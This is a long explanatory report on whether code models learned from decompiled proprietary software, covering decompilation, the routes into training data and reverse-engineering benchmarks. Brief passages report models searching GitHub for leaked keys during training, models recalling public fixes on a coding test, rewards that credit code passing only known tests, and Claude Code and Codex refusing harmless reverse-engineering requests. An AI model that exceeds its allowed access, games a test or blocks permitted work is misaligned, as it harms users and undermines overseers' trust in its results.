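# Whether frontier code models were trained on decompiled proprietary software, and how a developer could find out

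## Decompiled code and how code models are trained

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language such as C or Python that people can read and edit. A compiler translates source code into a binary, a file of machine code, the instructions a processor runs. Most commercial software is sold only as a binary. Its owner usually keeps the source code secret and does not license others to copy or reuse it, which makes the software proprietary. Decompilation turns a binary back into readable source code that behaves the same way.

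Until recently, decompiling a program was slow expert work. Volunteers needed about 21 months to decompile the Nintendo game *Ocarina of Time*, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2022). AI has cut that time sharply. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) describes a developer who used 17 AI agents to rebuild a playable version of a 2009 Call of Duty game from its executable. Decompilation produces source code, which AI companies use to train code models, the AI models that write software. It is therefore fair to ask whether the most capable of them, the frontier models, learned partly from decompiled proprietary programs. Answering that requires knowing what decompiled code looks like and what "trained on" can mean.

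### What compiling discards and keeps

Compiling a program removes its comments and layout, which the processor doesn't need. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-assisted source recovery, also lists meaningful variable names, custom data structures and class hierarchies as lost. Compilers rearrange the remaining code to make it run faster. They copy small functions into the places that call them, unroll loops and delete code that cannot affect the result. Many different source texts can compile to the same machine code, so no decompiler can determine for certain which one the programmer wrote.

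A compiled program keeps what it needs when it runs, including its logic, its numbers and the text it displays or logs. Numbers sometimes change form. *Recall-Oriented Precise Binary-to-Source Function Matching* (2026) gives an example from code that draws guide lines over a picture. The source divides the width by 3, while the binary multiplies it by 0.33333334. The binary also merges three source functions into one.

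Some names can also survive, because a binary may include a symbol table that lists the names of its functions and global variables. Vendors often remove this table before shipping. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026) shows a function from the malware Mirai, whose source is public, next to its decompiled version, which keeps the global name `table_key` but not the programmer's local names `k1` to `k4`.

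### A worked example

A billing program might contain a short C function that uses the constants `GRACE_DAYS` and `MAX_FEE`, which the programmer has set elsewhere to 14 and 25000.

```c
/* Late fee in cents: 1.5% a day after the grace period, capped. */
int late_fee(const struct invoice *inv, int today)
{
    int days = today - inv->due_day - GRACE_DAYS;
    if (days <= 0) return 0;
    int fee = inv->amount * days * 15 / 1000;
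    if (fee > MAX_FEE) {
        log_event("late fee capped");
        fee = MAX_FEE;
    }
    return fee;
}
```

Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, translates machine instructions into an intermediate language, traces how control and data flow through them, and prints something close to C. For a stripped 32-bit binary the result would look roughly like this:

```c
int FUN_00401000(int param_1, int param_2)
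{
  int iVar1;

  iVar1 = (param_2 - *(int *)(param_1 + 4)) + -0xe;
  if (iVar1 < 1) {
    return 0;
  }
  iVar1 = (*(int *)(param_1 + 8) * iVar1 * 0xf) / 1000;
  if (25000 < iVar1) {
    FUN_004010a0("late fee capped");
    iVar1 = 25000;
  }
  return iVar1;
}
```

`FUN_00401000` means only "the function at address 00401000", and `iVar1` is a name Ghidra generated for an integer. The invoice structure has been replaced by address arithmetic, so the due date is now the value stored 4 bytes past `param_1`. Ghidra does not infer such structures automatically, according to *Program Annotations Affecting the Decompiler* in its manual. The manual also describes `undefined4`, a type common in this kind of output, as four bytes of unknown kind. The 14 and the 15 now appear in hexadecimal (`0xe`, `0xf`), and the log message is unchanged.

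A person or an AI model can then tidy this up:

```c
// Calculates the overdue penalty for an account.
int calculate_penalty(Account *account, int current_day)
{
    int overdue_days = current_day - account->due_date - 14;
    if (overdue_days < 1) {
        return 0;
    }
    int penalty = account->balance * overdue_days * 15 / 1000;
    if (penalty > 25000) {
        write_log("late fee capped");
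        penalty = 25000;
    }
    return penalty;
}
```

This reads like ordinary source code, but every name in it is a guess and the comment is new. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) measured how good such guesses are. For a function that counts vowels, the programmer's names were `text`, `count`, `i` and `c`, and Claude Sonnet 5 guessed `str_ptr`, `vowelCount`, `index` and `currentChar`. On 20 functions too new for any model to have memorised, the model recovered a little of the original naming. Its names scored 0.309 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.237 for names matched to the wrong function and 0.435 for hand-picked synonyms.

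A reader can't tell this from the cleaned-up text. An AI judge rated raw Ghidra output 1.46 out of 5 for usefulness and the cleaned-up version 4.89, though one human rater, on a smaller sample, put the two much closer together. Correctness barely changed: of 125 test cases, 77 compiled and passed their tests in raw form, and 75 did after the clean-up. Anyone searching a collection of code would spot `FUN_00401000` immediately, but `calculate_penalty` looks like ordinary source code, and only the numbers and the log message still link it to the original.

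### Matching decompilation

Matching decompilation aims to produce source code that compiles to the original binary byte for byte, which adds a check that readable output lacks. The decomp.me *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how volunteers do this on a shared website. A contributor writes C for one function, and the site compiles it, compares the result with the original instructions, and scores the difference. A match usually requires the compiler and settings that the original developer used. Once the compiled code matches the original instructions, the function is certain to behave as it did in the shipped program.

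Even a small difference can make a candidate fail the comparison. *Echo* (Bi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system for this task and gives examples of near misses. One candidate treated a character as a signed number where the original had an unsigned one, which changed a single load instruction. Another tested for multiples of 3 and 5 instead of 11 and 13. The compiler had turned the original divisors into long multiplication constants, so the repair took some arithmetic. *Echo* works on one function at a time and ignores differences in memory addresses, which is a slightly looser standard than requiring an identical file.

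A strict pass-or-fail test suits AI agents because they can retry for hours without a human grading each attempt, as TechSpot points out. Not every project achieves an exact match. The team that rebuilt the 1997 game LEGO Island has a functionally complete version, but its leader, MattKC, believes a byte-accurate one is impossible, according to Hackaday's *Reverse Engineering LEGO Island* (2025).

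Even a perfect match leaves parts of the original source unknown. Names and comments don't affect the compiled instructions, so the check cannot test them. *Decaf* (2026) notes that different data types can also produce identical code. Two teams that both match the same game could therefore publish files with the same logic but quite different wording.

### Leaked source and independent rewrites

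Decompiled code is easy to confuse with leaked source, which is the owner's original code, including comments and file names, that got out through theft or a mistake rather than through a decompiler. Independent rewrites are also different from decompiled code, because a programmer studies what a program does and writes new code that does the same. In the strictest form, called a clean room, the people who write the new code never see the old code. A project's label does not always show how its makers wrote it, so a free clone of a commercial application could be a true rewrite, lightly disguised decompiler output or a mixture.

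*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) summarises a scale from research on copied code that can be used to compare such texts. Type I clones are identical apart from spacing and comments. In Type II, names in the code differ too, in Type III some statements also differ, and Type IV clones do the same job with different code. A reformatted leak of `late_fee` would be Type I. Compared with the original, the tidied version above is about Type III, and a rewrite from scratch would normally be Type IV.

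However, the scale measures how similar two pieces of code are, not whether one came from the other. Decompiled code from a heavily optimised binary can differ from the original as much as a rewrite does. The original comment in `late_fee` would be good evidence of a leak, since no binary contains it. The 14 days and the cap of 25000 are weaker evidence, because a customer could work out both from the bills.

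### How developers train a code model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. In pre-training, the model predicts each fragment of a large body of text and code from what came before it, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct fragment slightly more likely. Some developers end this stage by training on selected data, a step often called midtraining. If the training data includes a decompiled file, the model learns to predict it like any other text.

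Post-training follows, usually in two stages. The developer first trains the model on example requests with good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the score can come from unit tests, which are small programs that check whether an answer works. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach for a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In that case, AI models also wrote the tests.

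A large part of the data used to train code models is now synthetic, meaning that an AI model wrote it. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) says that frontier models generated training data for that model, that the results were checked automatically, and that the example stage alone used nearly as much text as pre-training. A list of the repositories used in pre-training may therefore omit much of what a model learned from. A synthetic file could also be a rewrite of a decompiled one, with nothing in its text to show it.

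A model could also learn from proprietary software through scored tasks, even if nobody put decompiled source into its training data. In *RL Decompiler*, hytopoulos trained a small open model to decompile by giving it assembly code, the readable form of machine instructions, and asking for C++. A script compiled each answer and compared the result with the target. Code that failed to compile earned 0, and a perfect match would have earned 1. About six and a half hours of training raised the average score on 39 test samples from 0.06 to 0.39. The targets came from solutions to programming contests, not proprietary software, but the scoring didn't need their source code, so a developer could set the same exercise with commercial binaries.

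### Four questions in one

"Was this model trained on that program?" sounds like a single question. It contains at least four:

1. **Collection:** did the data that the developer gathered contain the code?
2. **Training:** did the developer train the model on it? Filters and the removal of duplicates can discard a file before training begins.
3. **Memorisation:** did the model store that text, so that it can reproduce it?
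4. **Influence:** does the code change what the model writes?

An experiment by Meeus and colleagues shows how much the answers can differ. They used OLMo 3, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public, and compared the 32-billion-parameter model before and after midtraining. They gave both versions the opening of a function from the midtraining data and had them write the rest. One function contained fixed values for particular cities.

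The later version's answer shared little wording with the original. It scored 0.26 on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, and Meeus and colleagues count a text as near-verbatim only at 0.75 or above. They then had an AI agent run both functions on a set of test inputs, and the outputs matched 80% of the time. The earlier version, from before midtraining, wrote a function with unrelated logic, and its outputs matched the original's on none of the inputs.

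This function was collected and used in training. The test for memorisation of its text was negative, but the function clearly influenced the model, which wrote the same city rules in its own arrangement. A developer who had only compared texts would have missed this influence.

Depending on the model and language, the models in the study reproduced the behaviour but not the wording of between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions, and reproduced another 0.3% to 1.0% nearly word for word. They reproduced neither the behaviour nor the wording of most functions, although they had certainly trained on them. A model's failure to reproduce a program is therefore poor evidence that it wasn't trained on that program.

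Matching a function's behaviour also does not prove that a model was trained on that function. The earlier version of the 32-billion-parameter model matched up to 6.3% of the C functions before midtraining, either because they were easy to guess or because it had already been trained on similar code. Comparing the two versions does not fully isolate the effect of training on these functions, because midtraining added far more than the functions under test, and some of the gain may come from general improvement at coding.

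It is also hard to trace what a model learned to a single file. The Python functions whose behaviour a model reproduced without their wording had on average 83 close relatives in the data (different code with much the same meaning), compared with about 14 for functions that were not reproduced at all. The city function had relatives of this kind. If several teams have decompiled, ported and tidied up a popular game, their versions could form a similar group, and a model might learn the game's logic from the group without storing any one file.

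## How decompiled code can get into training data

Decompiled code could reach an AI company in a public repository, in private code that the company buys, in a user's coding session, in text that another model wrote, or as part of a post-training task. AI companies gather ordinary code in all of these ways. It is much harder to show that a particular decompiled program got into a particular model's training data by one of these routes, and most of the evidence falls well short of showing this.

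### Public repositories

Model developers collect public code by copying repositories from hosts such as GitHub and by crawling the web. Decompiled games have been available there for years. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) describes why people make them: hobbyists port old games to new machines, modders want to change them, speedrunners look for glitches that save time, and archivists recreate source code that might otherwise disappear. Ports and mods go faster when many people can work on the same source, so teams tend to publish it.

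According to TechSpot, volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the decompilations that AI helped finish in 2026. If those teams published as they went, as is usual, much of their work could already have been used to train a model in 2023.

The supply of decompiled code grew quickly in autumn 2026. Within a few weeks, projects for *GoldenEye 007*, *Super Smash Bros. Melee* and *Halo: Combat Evolved* all passed major milestones. Better models and better tools both contributed. For example, a static recompiler translates a whole game's machine instructions into C without trying to make the result readable, and one such tool can now do this for a console's entire library.

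On October 15, 2026, decomp.dev, a website where hobbyists shared tools and tracked game decompilations, announced that it was closing. Its pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, wrote that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made matching decompilation much faster and had broken the community. Some people copied human-led projects, had AI finish them and contributed little in return, while others raced to release ports that barely worked. Encounter could no longer keep track of which projects were mainly human work.

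Each copied project contains most of the original team's files plus some AI-written additions, so the same game can appear in a dataset many times in slightly different forms. This matters because Meeus and colleagues found that the functions whose logic a model learned tended to have many similar functions in the data. The closure also removed a convenient list that developers could have used to keep decompilation projects out of a training set.

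GPT-6 Astra was already on the market when people used it to decompile these games, so its skill must have come from something older. The code that hobbyists published in October 2026 can only affect models whose developers collected training data after that.

Clones of commercial applications are harder to classify because some may contain no decompiled code. Mostly functional AI-written versions of Microsoft Office and Adobe's Creative Cloud programs appeared in the same weeks, and TechSpot notes that open-source clones of the Adobe programs showed up on GitHub almost overnight. Small game developers also complained to Koebler's outlet about AI-made "clean room" clones of their games.

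Decompiled Android apps are another likely source. An Android app usually ships as bytecode, an intermediate form that keeps the names of classes and methods unless the vendor scrambles them. Free tools can turn the bytecode back into fairly readable Java within minutes, and anyone can upload the result. A crawler that collects Java files would probably collect these along with the rest.

### What filters would catch

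Model developers discard much of the data they collect, and some filter repositories by licence. This filter can miss a decompiled game because a licence is just a text file that the uploader adds. If someone posts the game under a permissive licence, which lets anyone reuse the code, an automatic check would let the repository through even though the uploader had no right to grant that licence.

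*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a much stricter filter. SWE-rebench, a collection of coding tasks, started from 30,000 permissively licensed repositories and 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project). To be included, a pull request had to solve a well-described problem and come with tests, at least one of which failed before the change and passed after it. That left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the pull requests.

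Most matching decompilation projects would fail this filter, because their contributors check their work by comparing binaries and have little use for unit tests. Pre-training doesn't require tests, so a project that can't be used as a scored task could still end up in the pre-training data as plain text.

Public repositories are the most likely way for decompiled code to reach a model, because they have contained it for years and developers train on public code. This doesn't show how much decompiled code, if any, a particular model was trained on, or which programs it came from.

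### Leaked source

Leaked source code can get into training data through the same repositories. In March 2026 the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, became public, and other accounts then posted complete copies. A host can take those copies down, but the code stays in any dataset that already includes it.

A leak like Claude Code's is easier to investigate than a decompiled game because Anthropic has the original files and could search a dataset for them word for word. The leak also shows that AI developers, who may collect other companies' proprietary code, have proprietary code of their own that a rival could accidentally collect.

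### Private code for sale

AI companies have also begun to pay for code that crawlers can't reach. 404 Media's *Google Is Quietly Buying Code From Play Store Developers to Train AI* reports that Google emailed some Android developers in June 2026 about a confidential pilot. Google offered to pay for the code behind current apps, old prototypes and side projects. Developers would keep their rights and could sell the same code elsewhere.

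The email did not mention AI, but it linked to a page about partnerships to improve Google's AI products. It also said such code could be used to build coding tests and benchmarks, so proof that Google bought an app's code would not prove that a model was trained on it.

The best-documented sale is of internal data from Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. Google won the bankruptcy auction in August with a bid of $10 million, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026). The sale included software as well as the employ– emails and chats that caused most of the argument. The draft contracts list 516 source code repositories with roughly 30 million lines of code, 43,170 pull requests and 372,585 commits (saved changes), PPC Land (2026) reported. They also cover libraries and object code (compiled binaries).

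*Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a judge approved the sale on November 17, 2026. By then Google had agreed to leave out employees' medical data, drug test results and disciplinary records, among other things, and to let an independent assessor review the rest. Those protections concern personal data and do not establish who wrote the code. Google has said it intends to train AI models on the material.

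Failed startups sell their code in smaller lots. Gizmodo reported that SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, runs a marketplace called Asset Hub where they can license their source code, documents, Slack messages and emails. It had handled more than 150 deals by October 2026, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder, Keelan Miskell, received about $25,000 for his crypto startup's code.

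Turing, which supplies training data to AI developers, announced in December 2025 that it was acquiring full private repositories from defunct startups under the name Project Lazarus, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers acquire a defunct startup solely to get another private repository for making coding tasks.

These sellers mainly offer code that their own staff wrote, but decompiled code could be mixed in with it. An engineer might have decompiled a supplier's driver to fix a compatibility problem, or studied a competitor's app and kept the output. Companies also use AI to reverse-engineer old business software, including the programs that run on bank mainframes, and probably keep the results in private repositories. Any estimate of how often such code is included in a sale would be a guess.

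### Selling code that the seller does not own

A company selling its data can hand over files it has no right to sell. *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in Europe, a defunct company cannot sell customer records it had no right to. The same problem arises with code, because a typical repository mixes employees' work with open-source libraries, components licensed from suppliers and code from contractors, and the company may not own all of it.

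The August drafts of the Spirit sale show how a sale can go ahead without settling whether the material infringes someone's rights. Spirit promised only that it owned the assets and had authority to sell them, and that promise expired when the sale closed. Google took everything "as is" and gave up any infringement claim against Spirit, although it kept the right to sue over fraud. If Google later found a supplier's decompiled driver in one of the 516 repositories, it would have little recourse against Spirit. At $10 million for everything, it would also have had little commercial reason to look. The parties agreed to further conditions before the judge approved the sale.

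Checking what is in such a purchase would take real work, because the drafts call for complete version histories, which contain every saved change. A decompiled file that an engineer added in 2019 and deleted the next day would still be in the history, but a buyer that scanned only the latest files would miss it.

Removing personal details could make checking even harder. The version history names the author of each change, which helps anyone trying to trace a file's origin, but a thorough clean-up might well remove those names because they are personal information about employees. The drafts also allow Google to pass the cleaned data to other companies, with no limit on how many times it can be transferred. After two or three sales, a buyer might not know which company a file came from, let alone whether somebody there had decompiled it.

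### Users' coding sessions

People who decompile software with an AI model usually send the code to the company that runs the model. The user's agent runs a decompiler, or opens the program's files, and puts the output into the prompt. The model returns tidier code, the agent tests it, and the process repeats. The resulting session log would be close to ideal data for training a model to decompile, because it contains the raw decompiled output, the cleaned-up source and a record of which attempts worked.

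In November 2026, researchers at the security company Intezer used AI agents to rebuild source code for Slack, Apple's file manager Finder, and a backdoor from the TinyTurla malware family (Zorz, 2026, *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*). They worked from the shipped programs and the vendors' documentation. The rebuilt Slack ran well enough for them to add an autocomplete feature.

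Intezer published the most detailed figures for the backdoor. The agents wrote about 3,100 lines of source, which compiled to 296,960 bytes, compared with 291,840 for the original. BinDiff, which compares the structure of binaries, matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions and scored the two files at 92.8% similar. That falls short of matching decompilation, in which the source compiles to the same machine code as the original. The researchers said the score describes "shape", and they checked each function's behaviour separately.

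Several companies' models took part. OpenAI's Codex ran the rebuild of the backdoor, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, filled three other roles. Anthropic's Claude went through Slack's client code, which ships in minified form, with names shortened and layout removed. Claude had to pick out the third-party libraries, which account for most of the client's more than 500,000 functions. A log of that session would therefore contain much code that Slack's owner didn't write, and finding that code in a training set would not by itself show that it came from Slack's client.

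Whether any of this becomes training data depends on the provider's terms and the user's settings. GitHub changed its terms in March 2026 so that it can train on individual users' interaction data, meaning what they type into its Copilot assistant and what they get back, unless they opt out. It added that it does not train on the contents of private repositories "at rest", meaning code in storage, but a user who opens a private file in Copilot may turn it into interaction data. Kourabi and Patel also say that Cursor and Windsurf, which make coding tools, use selected user data to improve their own models.

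Some coding tools train on sessions, and some sessions contain decompiled commercial software, so it is a fair guess that some of that software has been used for training. Intezer's work doesn't establish this, because Zorz does not report what kind of accounts the researchers used, and companies often buy access on terms that rule out training.

### Limits on reverse engineering by users

In late October 2026, users began to report that AI companies were obstructing this work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering*, users said Claude Code was refusing even harmless requests, including some made through a popular tool called Reverse Engineer Anything. One user posted a supposed new instruction telling the model to build original games rather than recreate a specific existing one. The reports came amid a flood of cloned games,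 and scammers had threatened to clone some developers' demos into complete games before the developers could release the originals.

OpenAI's users had similar trouble. *Reverse Engineer Anything* (Koebler, 2026) describes warnings, restricted accounts and a ban for a user who had reverse engineered Samsung televisions with Codex. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied that the blocks were "mostly accidental", that OpenAI had no rule against reverse engineering with Codex, and that a fix was coming. So Anthropic's restrictions may reflect a policy on cloning games, while OpenAI's seem to be at least partly a mistake.

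We can't infer much about training data from either company's limits. They govern what a model will do for a user, and the company's servers receive the decompiled code even if the model refuses the request. If the limits last, they may still reduce how much of this code enters session logs. Koebler found that people were moving to open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers, where the developer can't see the code. If they then publish the results on GitHub, every developer's crawler can collect the code, instead of one company having it in its logs.

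### Text that another model wrote

Developers use models to generate training data in bulk, so code from one model's context or training data can end up in another model's training data. How much is passed on depends largely on whether the code is in the first model's context or was only in its training data.

A model that only learned from the code would probably pass on very little. The models that Meeus and colleagues tested reproduced only a few percent of functions, even when given the opening lines. The rate should be lower still when a developer asks for new programming exercises, because the request doesn't normally include the opening of a proprietary function. Anything the model does pass on may be the code's logic more than its wording.

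A model with a decompiled file in its prompt can include nearly all of the file's content in its output. If asked to translate a decompiled C function into Python, for example, it would keep the logic and change almost all of the text.

Some synthetic data contains other people's code unchanged. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-smith, a method for making debugging tasks out of real repositories. A model installs the repository, and the method then adds bugs, for instance by asking a model to insert subtle errors or by automatically removing loops. It keeps only the bugs that break at least one existing test. Apart from these bugs, the repository stays as it was.

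Logs of earlier training runs also count as at least partly model-written text. According to Kourabi and Patel, AI companies keep these logs and use them in later training, including midtraining. A decompiled file that an agent opened during one run could therefore become training text for the next model, labeled only as part of that run. Each step is ordinary practice, but it is conjecture that decompiled proprietary code has gone through all of them.

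### Scored tasks

Post-training also creates demand for copies of commercial software. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that more than 35 companies sell environments, simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and earns a score. Some hire developers to imitate the look of sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats, at about $20,000 a site, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of these imitations. Others offer imitations of Slack, Salesforce or Gmail.

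Imitation apps sold for training models are mostly not a direct route for proprietary code, because the sellers imitate what a user sees and the model learns to click through the screens. An imitation of DoorDash can teach a model where the checkout button is without containing any of DoorDash's source code.

AI decompilation could put proprietary code into the training environments that developers buy. Intezer's agents rebuilt Slack's client from Slack's own program. They couldn't download the server, so they wrote a compatible one using Slack's documentation and the real app's network traffic. The client and server together are roughly what a seller of environments needs. A seller that worked the same way would be delivering client code derived from Slack's program, and the developer that bought it might not know.

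Coding tasks expose a model directly to source code, because the model has to read a repository before it can change it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Developers can also make tasks from private repositories, and Kourabi and Patel think the leading developers probably turn both real changes and artificial bugs into tasks. Any decompiled code in a repository would be included with the rest of its code.

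A developer could also set decompilation as the task, as hytopoulos did, but use commercial binaries. The model would write the decompiled code during the run, so a search of the initial dataset would not find it. The object code in the Spirit sale could be used this way, although there is no indication that Google plans to do so.

Finally, an agent with internet access can find code that nobody put in the dataset. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that some of its models had searched GitHub during training (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*).

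A decompiled file that an agent only reads during reinforcement learning would have little direct effect on the model, because developers usually train the model on the text it wrote and leave out the text its tools returned. If the agent copied a function from the file and scored well, training would make the model more likely to write that function again. If the developer later trained a model on the complete log, the whole file would become training text.

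### How the routes compare

The table's last column rates how well the evidence connects each route to decompiled or leaked proprietary code, not just to code in general.

| Route | Documented | Only possible | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public repositories and crawls | Decompiled games are public, and some projects are years old (Koebler, TechSpot); developers train on public code | A given project survived the filters and reached a given model | Strongest of the routes, but circumstantial |
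| Leaked source | The Claude Code source became public in March 2026, and mirrors followed | A developer collected a mirror and trained on it | Moderate |
| Purchased private code | Google is buying repositories from Spirit (PPC Land, Smalley) and has made offers to app developers (404 Media); failed startups sell theirs | The repositories contain decompiled code | Weak |
| Users' coding sessions | Intezer rebuilt Slack and Finder with AI agents (Zorz); some coding tools train on user data (SmarterArticles, Kourabi and Patel) | A provider trained on a session that contained decompiled code | Moderate |
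| Text that another model wrote | Developers train on synthetic code and on logs of earlier runs (Kourabi and Patel) | The first model had seen decompiled code and passed it on | Weak |
| Scored tasks | Developers buy imitations of commercial products and make tasks from repositories (Kourabi and Patel); agents have searched GitHub during training (Kovacs) | The tasks use commercial binaries, or an agent copied decompiled code | Weak |

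## What skill at decompiling shows about training data

GPT-6 Astra helped hobbyists turn commercial games back into source code, but this doesn't show that OpenAI trained it on decompiled commercial software, because models can learn to decompile in other ways. Researchers have taught models to do it using open-source code, and models do well at decompiling programs they cannot have seen.

### Scores on private programs

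*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) introduced SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, or working out what a program does from its binary. Specialists spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs from scratch in C, C++, Rust and Go, averaging about 16,900 lines each. The programs include games, file compressors, network software, device firmware and harmless imitation malware. The team compiled them in different ways to produce 262 binaries and protected about half of these against analysis. Each binary has six automatically graded tasks. For example, one compressor can pack files but not unpack them, and the AI agent has to write a decoder that restores six archives exactly.

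The programs are private because recognising a program makes it much easier to analyse. An agent that recognises a particular compressor can predict roughly what each part should do before analysing it. Changing a public program slightly doesn't solve this, since its overall design stays recognisable.

GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the binaries in SRE-Bench on one attempt and 99.2% within four, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. A binary counts as solved only if the agent completes all six of its tasks. Spence and colleagues also report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 82.1% and 98.1%, and its Claude Mythos 5.1 solved 53.9% and 61.8%.

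These scores come from runs with the models' security safeguards turned off and no spending limit. The public version of GPT-6 Astra produced a gradable result for only 181 of the 262 binaries, largely because it refused many of the tasks. It solved 149 of those 181 (82.3%). The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol solved 31.5% of its gradable binaries, and that of Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%.

No model could have remembered SRE-Bench's private programs, so the best models have a skill that carries over to new binaries. However, the benchmark can't show where that skill came from, because a model could have learned it from decompiled commercial software. It also measures understanding more than decompilation, because most of its tasks don't ask for the program's source code.

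A big difference in score doesn't have to come from a difference in training data either. With the same training, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5.8% of the binaries on one attempt at medium reasoning effort and 55.8% at maximum effort. Tools also do some of the decompiling. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), the public leaderboard, notes that agents used disassembly and decompilation in nearly every run, whether they scored well or badly, so Ghidra or a similar tool had often made the first translation.

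How an agent searches a program also matters. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compared people and agents on the same two small reverse-engineering challenges. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within a point of the best human or higher, while six other agents were much less consistent. Human analysts kept returning to code they had already read, but the strong agents mostly fetched new parts of the binary. A model could plausibly learn to search like that from ordinary coding tasks.

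### Learning from open-source code

Anyone with an open-source program can produce both halves of a decompilation exercise:

1. Take a function whose source is public and compile it, usually several times with different optimisation settings.
2. Turn the machine code into assembly, or run it through Ghidra.
3. Give the model that text and train it to predict the original source.
4. Repeat this for millions of functions, then test the model on binaries that were not in the training set.

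*LLM4Decompile* (Tan, Luo and colleagues, 2024) did this with ExeBench, a public collection of five million C functions. The researchers compiled the functions at four optimisation levels and removed near-duplicates. That left 7.2 million examples that compiled and a further 1.6 million that could also run.

LLM4Decompile tested its models on 164 programming problems, with the solutions translated into C and compiled. A decompiled function counted as correct if it compiled and passed the problem's tests. The starting model, DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion parameters, got none right. After training on decompilation, it averaged 45.4%, compared with 16.0% for GPT-4o, then one of the strongest general models. On functions from real projects, which depend on other code, it reached only 18.0%.

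These scores are low by current standards, but the change from 0% to 45.4% shows that a model can learn the skill from pairs made from open-source code. DeepSeek-Coder's original training data might have contained some decompiled programs, but if so, they weren't enough for it to solve any of these problems.

Real programs are harder to pair with their source, because the compiler merges functions and moves code around. *Decompile-Bench* (Tan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) made the compiler record which source lines each instruction came from, then matched each binary function to the source function that shared the most lines with it. It collected about 100 million binary functions from 3,961 permissively licensed C and C++ projects, and kept two million pairs after removing library code and duplicates.

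Training a small version of LLM4Decompile on a tenth of those pairs raised its score on the programming problems from 16.2% to 20.9%. The same amount of unfiltered data lowered it to 15.9%. The size of a binary collection is therefore a poor guide to how much a model could learn from it.

Decompile-Bench may contain some decompiled code. It selected projects by licence, popularity and whether they had a standard build file, and a decompiled game uploaded under a permissive licence could meet all three conditions. But the method doesn't need decompiled code, and a company could apply it to source code that its own staff wrote.

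Later systems split up the problem. In *SK2Decompile*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one model to recover a function's structure with placeholder names and another to replace the placeholders with meaningful ones. About 70% of the system's output passed the tests on the same family of programming problems.

By 2026 a model didn't necessarily need special training to decompile code well. Kohli and colleagues compared decompilation methods on 45,000 samples, and the best at recovering working code was Agent4Decompile, which uses an off-the-shelf model. It compiles and runs each draft and feeds the errors back to the model. But the methods they tested did much worse with languages other than C.

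### Rewards from recompiling

A developer can use reinforcement learning to teach a model to decompile without the original source code. hytopoulos rewarded a small model only for matching the target's compiled instructions. Training cut the number of test answers containing no code from 28 of 39 to 7, so part of the gain came from learning to answer in the right form. Among the answers that compiled, the average score still roughly doubled, from about 0.24 to 0.48. The reward did not favour readable code, and the trained model wrote address arithmetic where a programmer would have used a named structure.

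Other rewards do use the source. When SK2Decompile's first model writes a function that fails to compile, it earns 0. If the function compiles, it earns 1 plus a measure of how well its placeholder names overlap with those in the correct answer:

```
overlap = names found in both / names found in either
```

Suppose the correct answer uses `func1`, `var1`, `var2` and `field1`, and the model writes `func1`, `var1`, `var2` and `var3`. The two answers share three of the five distinct names, so the overlap is 0.6 and the reward is 1.6.

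*When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) points out that neither this reward nor the usual tests check inputs the model hasn't been shown. A function that compiles and passes every known test gets full credit even if it behaves differently from the original on other inputs. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) uses a broader reward based on compilation, execution, structure and meaning. Its model revises each answer over several turns and is penalized if a revision makes the answer worse.

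A model's skill at decompiling doesn't show which binaries it was trained on. Two developers could both reward their models for writing code that compiles to the same instructions as the original binary, one using open-source programs and the other commercial ones, and both models might end up equally good at decompiling.

### Reasons to suspect recall

The suspicion is better founded for games that volunteers had worked on for years before AI helped finish them. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on the volunteers' published files, the model may have memorized some of the decompiled code. It couldn't have copied functions that nobody had finished, but it would have learned each game's data structures and naming conventions from the finished ones.

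Some of these successes also have a simpler explanation. People who continue an existing project usually give the agent the project's files, so it can read the volunteers' work without having been trained on it.

Recall affects the scores of current models. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that the company removed 63 of the model's solutions from a coding test because the model had recalled the public fix from training. The test used source code, not binaries.

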